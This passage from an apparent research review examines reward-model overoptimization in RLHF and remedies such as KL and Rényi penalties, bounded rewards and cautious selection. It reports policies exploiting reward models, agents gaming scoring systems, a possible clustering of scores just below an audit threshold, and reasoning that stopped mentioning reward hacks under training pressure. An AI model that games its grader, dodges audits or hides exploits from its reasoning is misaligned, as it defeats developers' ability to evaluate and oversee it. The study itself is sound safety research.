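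The exploit a policy learned depended far more on the reward model than on the policy. This is evidence against chance discovery, which should produce different exploits in different runs. The Qwen-based reward model's error was visible before policy training. On the starting policies' own answers, it scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. A plausible explanation is causal Goodhart, in which specific details usually accompany knowledge in the training data and the policies learned, by ordinary trial and error, to supply the details without the knowledge.

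Not all reward model errors grow under optimization. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that agreed with it had much lower gold rewards than those that didn't, but about the same proxy reward. The reward models did not penalize sycophancy, but they did not reward it either, and it did not increase with training.

The two reward models evidently shared an error that a policy could exploit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen policy with the lower of the two models' scores, its answers grew to an average of 728 tokens. A language-model judge preferred them to the starting policy's answers 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when the policy trained on the Qwen-based score alone.

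### Adversarial training as a test

Adversarial training can help test whether attacks and ordinary overoptimization exploit related errors. An experimenter labels adversarial examples as bad, adds them to the reward model's training data, and trains a new policy against the retrained reward model. If overoptimization starts later than before, ordinary policy training was probably reaching related inputs. If nothing changes, the attacks exploited errors that don't matter in practice.

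Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary response beat an adversarial one. In the gold-reward experiment, the best gold reward improved only slightly, but the later decline nearly disappeared. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the new reward model was not much better in general.

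This is consistent with the finding that over-trained policies rarely write successful attacks, because the attacks only have to be related to the responses the policies do write. A reward model that learns to penalize a response full of nonsense may also give a lower score to a response with a few odd phrases.

Part of the benefit of adding adversarial examples probably doesn't depend on finding the reward model's weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with one that adds random responses to other prompts as bad examples, which makes the data set two to five times its original size. That method did quite well. But the amount of data alone can't explain why training was less stable with that method than with adversarial examples, or why adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse.

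Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) provide further evidence against the rival reading in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained reward models to resist several kinds of attack, including small edits and inserted sentences, and used them to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies moved less far from their starting point per token than policies trained with ordinary reward models. At 8 billion parameters, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained with a robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and answers from the policy trained with an ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied.

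The most strongly hardened reward model fitted ordinary comparisons worse than the original did, yet the policies trained against it were still better. A general improvement in accuracy can't explain that, so the gain seems to come from robustness.

It is less clear that Tamber and colleagues delayed overoptimization. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model beat the untrained model by 0.29 points on the judge's scale with a weak KL penalty and by 0.21 with a stronger one. The weaker penalty allows more optimization, which apparently still helped, so these runs may not have reached the point where quality declines.

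Their results also show why the existence of adversarial examples must be distinguished from policies' use of them. After hardening, an intensive search could still fool the 3-billion-parameter reward model in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of attack, compared with 93% to 99% before. Policies can therefore benefit from a hardened reward model even though it still has many adversarial examples.

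The results of both studies have another possible explanation. Bukharin and colleagues' added comparisons always prefer the ordinary response to the strange one. The reward model could therefore learn to give low scores to any response unlike the starting policy's, which would restrain a new policy much as a KL penalty does. Overoptimization would then start later regardless of which inputs the policy had been reaching. The smaller drift that Tamber and colleagues saw fits this explanation, as does the success of adding random responses.

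An experimenter could separate the two by comparing the effect of adding overrated responses with that of a control, which adds the same number of equally strange responses that the reward model already scores low. Only the overrated responses correct an error, so any extra delay they produced would be good evidence that training reaches related errors.

### Whether the policy knows its grader

None of these results requires the policy to have any information about its reward model. Gao and colleagues assumed in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart in the strong sense, and the larger policy they tested did not overoptimize sooner. Wang and colleagues have since used three methods to look for signs of strong adversarial Goodhart in small policies.

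A search for text addressed to the grader, such as a request for a high score, found none in 228 pairs of responses chosen because their proxy rewards differed much more than their gold rewards. An automatic search of 46,500 outputs found no genuine case either. This is evidence against crude manipulation, but a policy that understood its reward model might write what that model scores highly without addressing the grader.

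They also tested whether a policy can more easily exploit a reward model built on the same pretrained model, since the two might share blind spots. Reward models overrated responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to reward models from other families. But this bias was present before any optimization and hardly changed under best-of-n.

Sharing pretraining with the reward model did not detectably help policies exploit it in reinforcement learning. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward didn't match was 0.2 percentage points higher when the policy and reward model came from the same family, with a confidence interval from −10 to 10. The difference stayed within about 2 points up to 64 nats. By contrast, increasing the reward model's training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons reduced the unmatched share from 42%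 to 17% under best-of-64.

This negative result is useful, but it tests the policy's knowledge of the grader only indirectly. Two models can share pretraining and still be unable to predict what the other learned from preference data. A policy could also learn about an unrelated grader by reading a description of it. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters are also the least likely to show the effect.

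The other test involved audits during training. Whenever the Qwen-based reward model's score for a response exceeded the Llama-based one's by more than a threshold, the experimenters replaced its reward with the gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the error was large. A policy that had learned this rule might keep the gap between the two scores just below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more responses just below it than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference between the two audit conditions runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so its sign is uncertain.

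Training that punishes responses scoring above a threshold and rewards high scores below it tends to leave more responses just below it, so a real excess there would not prove that the policy knew the threshold. The audit rate also rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, so the policies were not avoiding audits on a large scale.

### Larger models and other graders

Newer models are much more capable than any in these experiments, and some often game scoring systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests in which the safety company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring system in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. We can therefore no longer safely assume that models are too weak to exploit a grader knowingly.

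But an agent that games a grader may not be exploiting a learned reward model. Developers also grade with programs that run tests, checks on final answers, and language models that follow written instructions. An agent can sometimes read a test file or work out from the task what the grader will check. It usually can't read a reward model trained on preferences, which affects the policy only through the scores used in training. Evidence that an agent understands a visible test is therefore weak evidence that it has a model of a hidden reward function.

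Gray Swan also tested agents that were no longer being trained, so an agent that tampered with a scorer was either using an understanding of it or repeating a habit from earlier training. The figures also include agents that crossed a boundary or undermined the purpose of a task, neither of which requires understanding the scorer.

A policy sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is exploiting its grader. Such statements can support the strong sense of adversarial Goodhart, but their absence can't rule it out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training signal put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, while terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent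 in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. So the model may not mention a grader because of how developers trained it. It may also have learned the exploit by trial and error and have nothing to report.

A more direct test would change only what the policy believes about its grader. For example, an experimenter could tell a trained policy that a different reward model will score its next answers and describe that model's preferences, without training the policy further. A policy that knowingly exploits its grader should adapt immediately, while one that has only learned a habit should continue as before. The experimenter would have to rule out ordinary instruction-following as the reason for any change.

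### A conjectured threshold

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* conjectures that agents start making their work harder to evaluate once they are capable enough. It calls this the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, and calls the ordinary pursuit of a fixed evaluation the Goodhart regime.

The argument treats the agent as dividing a limited budget between doing the work and weakening the evaluation. With a small budget, effort spent on the work brings the larger return. As the budget grows, that return diminishes while the return from weakening the evaluation is supposed to increase, so beyond some level of capability, weakening the evaluation becomes worthwhile. The paper also conjectures a "capability trap", a range just above this threshold in which a more capable agent produces worse results for its developer.

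The proof is incomplete because no one has shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps increasing with capability. The conjecture also assumes that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents improve. This could happen even if agents don't act strategically, because longer and more complicated work is harder to check.

Measuring how hard a policy's answers are to evaluate would not be enough to test the conjecture. The 1-billion-parameter Llama policy left 98% of factual questions unanswered, so its reward model had almost no facts to check. The policy that learned to write a single sentence produced no mathematics for its process reward model to evaluate. Both outcomes resemble the Campbell regime, but trial and error can explain them, and both policies were far below the frontier of capability.

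## Interventions on the optimizer: KL penalties, bounded rewards and cautious selection

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change how they optimize against it, by keeping the policy near its starting point, limiting the size of the reward, or selecting responses less aggressively. Each remedy suits some kinds of error better than others, so whether it works is some evidence about the cause of overoptimization.

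| Remedy | Should help if | Should help little if |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data | Errors are heavy-tailed, because extreme responses then cost almost no KL divergence |
| Clipping or bounding the reward | A few errors are enormous | Many errors are moderate, as with a general preference for length |
| Penalizing unfamiliar responses | The reward model overrates unfamiliar responses in particular | Errors are just as large on ordinary responses |

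If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, independent of quality and never large in isolated cases, limiting optimization should lower the gold reward. If a remedy works by limiting optimization, that is therefore evidence against such errors being the whole explanation, but it does not rule out the other candidate mechanisms.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, an effect they compare to early stopping.

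At the same KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, with no measurable difference in gold reward. A plausible reason for the higher proxy reward is that the penalty discourages changes that increase KL divergence without increasing proxy reward, so more of the policy's divergence comes from changes that do increase it.

In the earlier example with normal noise, the simple noise model predicts that a policy that gains one more point of proxy reward by favouring higher-scoring responses will also gain 0.8 points of gold reward. The gold reward did not change, which suggests that the errors depend on the response. This evidence is limited, because Gao and colleagues had seen signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run.

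They also noticed that PPO's limit on how far each update moves the policy from a recent version seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They couldn't explain this, but the retraining experiments of Ackermann and colleagues fit it, since most of their gain came from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. If distance from the starting policy were the problem, letting the policy move further should have made overoptimization worse. But that comparison used a single seed, and the original penalty may have been too strong.

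### Penalizing large changes in probability

KL divergence averages over all the policy's responses, so it can stay small while a few responses become vastly more common. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ gives those responses more weight:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\log E_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. If a policy doubles the probability of half of its responses and drops the rest, both the KL divergence and the Rényi divergence of order 2 are 0.69 nats. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy writes a one-in-a-billion kind of response 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats. With the more extreme threshold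 of 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats while the Rényi divergence rises to 18.4 nats.

The best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence also has a different form. Zhang and colleagues show that, unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, it multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to

$$\max(0,\; U - t)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

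where the threshold $t$ depends on the limit. For order 2, the factor grows in a straight line above the threshold, while under a KL limit it grows exponentially with the score. One very high score therefore has much less influence.

They tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which a power transformation made the proxy reward heavy-tailed and the gold reward collapsed under a KL penalty. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. With the original, lighter-tailed reward, the proxy and gold rewards did not diverge as clearly under the KL penalty. This fits the prediction that KL penalties fail specifically when rewards are heavy-tailed.

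In a second experiment, the heavy tail arose during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the policy's tokens directly and without the prompt. This setup encourages nonsense that scores well. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's rating rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the rating levelled off.

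These results differ from the 2022 finding. A penalty that only acts like early stopping moves the policy along a fixed curve of gold against proxy reward, while one that changes the curve must also change which responses become common. If the Rényi penalty changes the curve, the harm comes from a small set of responses whose probability increases greatly, rather than from the total distance the policy has moved. This would point to rare, large errors, either random or exploits found in training.

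But the comparison doesn't fully establish that the curve changed. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for every divergence. Since the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, the Rényi penalty was at least as strong for any given policy. In their plots of gold against proxy reward, the Rényi curves kept rising across the observed range while the KL curve turned down. The Rényi penalty could still have acted only as early stopping if its runs never reached the proxy rewards at which the KL runs declined. A sweep over penalty strengths for both divergences, compared at equal proxy reward, would show whether the curve changed.

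### Bounding the reward

A more direct way to limit extreme scores is to put a ceiling on the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the score of the policy's response and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. It is steepest when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and flattens as the policy pulls ahead.

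For a response that would otherwise tie with the reference, an error of one point raises the bounded reward from 0.50 to 0.73, and an error of ten points raises it to almost 1, so an error ten times as large adds only about twice as much reward. Bounding should therefore help a lot against rare, enormous errors, such as the reward for "the" in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues, and much less against a moderate preference for some feature.

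How much protection a bounded reward gives depends on the KL penalty. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before optimization. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that had a one-in-a-billion chance can appear at most about once in 45,000 samples. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it can appear up to about a third of the time.

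Bounding preserves the order of the scores if every response to a prompt has the same reference, so best-of-n would choose the same response with or without it. If bounding the reward prevents a decline in reinforcement learning, then the size of the scores caused at least part of that decline. The power transformation of Zhang and colleagues also preserves the order but enlarges extreme scores. It produced a collapse, which shows that size alone can matter. Their experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models give scores extreme enough to cause a collapse.

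Even if bounding the reward helps, it could do so for several reasons. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* gives two: very large rewards can lose their connection with quality, and they can destabilize the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Only the first is a Goodhart mechanism. Bounding would also reduce the damage from a causal error, because it weakens the incentive to keep exploiting a spurious feature. In the earlier length example, a unit of padding adds a third of a point to the score, which raises the bounded reward by about 0.083 for an answer level with the reference but by only 0.005 for an answer already four points ahead.

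### Tuning the strength of selection

For best-of-n, the simplest remedy is to use a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the gold reward peaks, and they developed HedgeTune to find it. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows all four of the patterns described earlier, so the gold reward does not have to decline.

HedgeTune can also tune two softer versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its rank from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ every response is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best $\lambda$ satisfies

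$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V, u) = 0$$

with the covariance taken over the responses the method selects. While the covariance is positive, higher-ranked responses are still better among those selected, and a larger $\lambda$ helps. Best-of-Poisson instead draws a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, it matches the ideal KL-regularized policy to within 0.007 nats at the same average proxy reward, so it offers a cheap way to imitate that policy without training.

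In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made proxy and gold rewards identical except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. When the reversal affected the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n had an expected gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. The reversal should start to hurt ordinary best-of-n at about that point, because the best of 50 draws falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

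They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n found the peak, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the same peak without the later decline. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the reward model.

None of this favours one Goodhart mechanism over another. HedgeTune needs gold scores for a calibration sample, and it uses only each response's rank and its gold reward. The calibration curve contains the same information, so the method finds where selection becomes harmful, whatever the cause.

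### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. Its analysis starts from $\varepsilon^2$, the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average squared error among its selected responses is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of the error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.5 at n = 100 and covers the whole scale at n = 400. A larger n makes the draws more likely to include a good response but also gives rare errors more influence, and best-of-n cannot adjust these two effects separately.

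Their method aims for a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each response by

$$\frac{\max(0,\; U - t)}{\beta}$$

This has the same form as the best policy under a Rényi limit of order 2. The method estimates the threshold $t$ from the sampled responses, then goes through them and accepts each with a probability proportional to this weight. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.55, and even the highest-scoring response becomes only 4.5 times as likely as before, no matter how many responses the method samples. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it allows for the possibility that very high scores on rare responses are wrong.

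They compared it with best-of-8,192 on several tasks, using four reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the starting policy, Mistral-7B.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
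| Llama-based, 3B | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

In the first row, best-of-n without pessimism, using the OpenAssistant model, left accuracy on GSM8K about six standard errors below its starting level. Independent noise can't cause that, however heavy its tail, so the model must have overrated wrong answers more than right ones. Pessimism helped a great deal here. But with the best reward model on GSM8K, it lost a substantial part of the gain, because high scores were trustworthy and caution kept the method from using them.

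The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each setting but kept n fixed at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen. They suspect this is because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and under their theory well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in such cases. Pessimism still has a practical advantage, since with a fixed $\beta$, more draws hardly ever made the results worse. As evidence about the cause, however, the gain over a badly chosen n is much like the gain from early stopping. The theory uses only the average squared error, so it applies equally to random and systematic errors.

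### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic selection limits every response in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify the responses it is likely to misjudge. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network's predictions should be worse on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. Reinforcement learning researchers had previously used the same kind of error as a bonus for exploration.

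The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the main reward model was from OpenAssistant. The prediction network was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
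| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the decline and also raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. Early stopping can't raise the peak, so the penalty must have changed which responses were selected. This result is therefore better evidence for out-of-distribution failure than any of the previous ones.

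Yu and colleagues also tried measuring unfamiliarity by predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. On GSM8K at n = 512, the best accuracy with this measure was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method and 71.2% for the reward alone. This also suggests that unfamiliarity matters mainly when it involves features that the reward model has learned to use.

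The last row of the table shows that on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. If the penalty only corrected the reward model's errors, it should have been of little use without the reward. Familiarity itself must therefore be related to correctness, at least on these tasks.

Format may explain part of the penalty's gain. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer lacked the required final-answer line. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues present these examples as evidence that the penalty detects reward hacking. But a separate check for the final-answer line might have produced some of the same gain, and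 they did not isolate its effect.

A better test would examine the error directly, by checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to less familiar answers when correctness and formatting are equal. If it does, the errors lie where extremal Goodhart predicts. Otherwise, the penalty is just a second measure of quality, and combining two imperfect measures can help with almost any kind of error, as averaging reward models does.

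### Inferring a cause from a cure

Most of these remedies can't distinguish the mechanisms even in principle. A smaller n, soft selection, pessimistic selection and the ideal policies under KL or Rényi penalties all decide how much more common to make a response from its proxy reward alone. If $w(u)$ is the weight they give to responses at rank $u$, the expected gold reward for a prompt is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,w(u)\,du$$

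so the cause of the errors matters only through the calibration curve $Q$, which can be the same for noise, a spurious feature and bad extrapolation. Bounding the reward changes the weights but not the curve. The penalty on unfamiliar responses is an exception because it uses information that the score doesn't contain.

Testing remedies in real training runs might reveal more, because these runs can differ from the ideal policies. But reinforcement learning also has more settings to choose, and a remedy may fail only because one was chosen poorly. In the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization. An experimenter who stopped at 0.01 could have concluded that KL penalties don't work and perhaps blamed heavy tails. Gao and colleagues mention sensitivity to hyperparameters, so their negative result calls for similar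 care.

These studies mostly look for a method that works, and they compare methods rather than explanations for the gain. Yu and colleagues, for instance, attribute the decline under best-of-n to out-of-distribution responses and design their remedy to address them. The remedy's success fits that explanation, but they didn't test how it would perform if the errors had another source.

An experimenter could test whether a remedy's success identifies the Goodhart mechanism by planting known errors in the reward. They could build three proxies from one gold reward: one with heavy-tailed random errors fixed for each response, one with a bonus for a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good answers, and one that overrates only responses unlike the training data. They could size the errors so that ordinary optimization peaks at about the same point with each proxy, then apply every remedy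 with the same amount of tuning. A remedy that worked on all three would be useful to developers but would not help identify the mechanism. If penalizing unfamiliar responses worked only on the third, its success with a real reward model would be much stronger evidence for extremal Goodhart.
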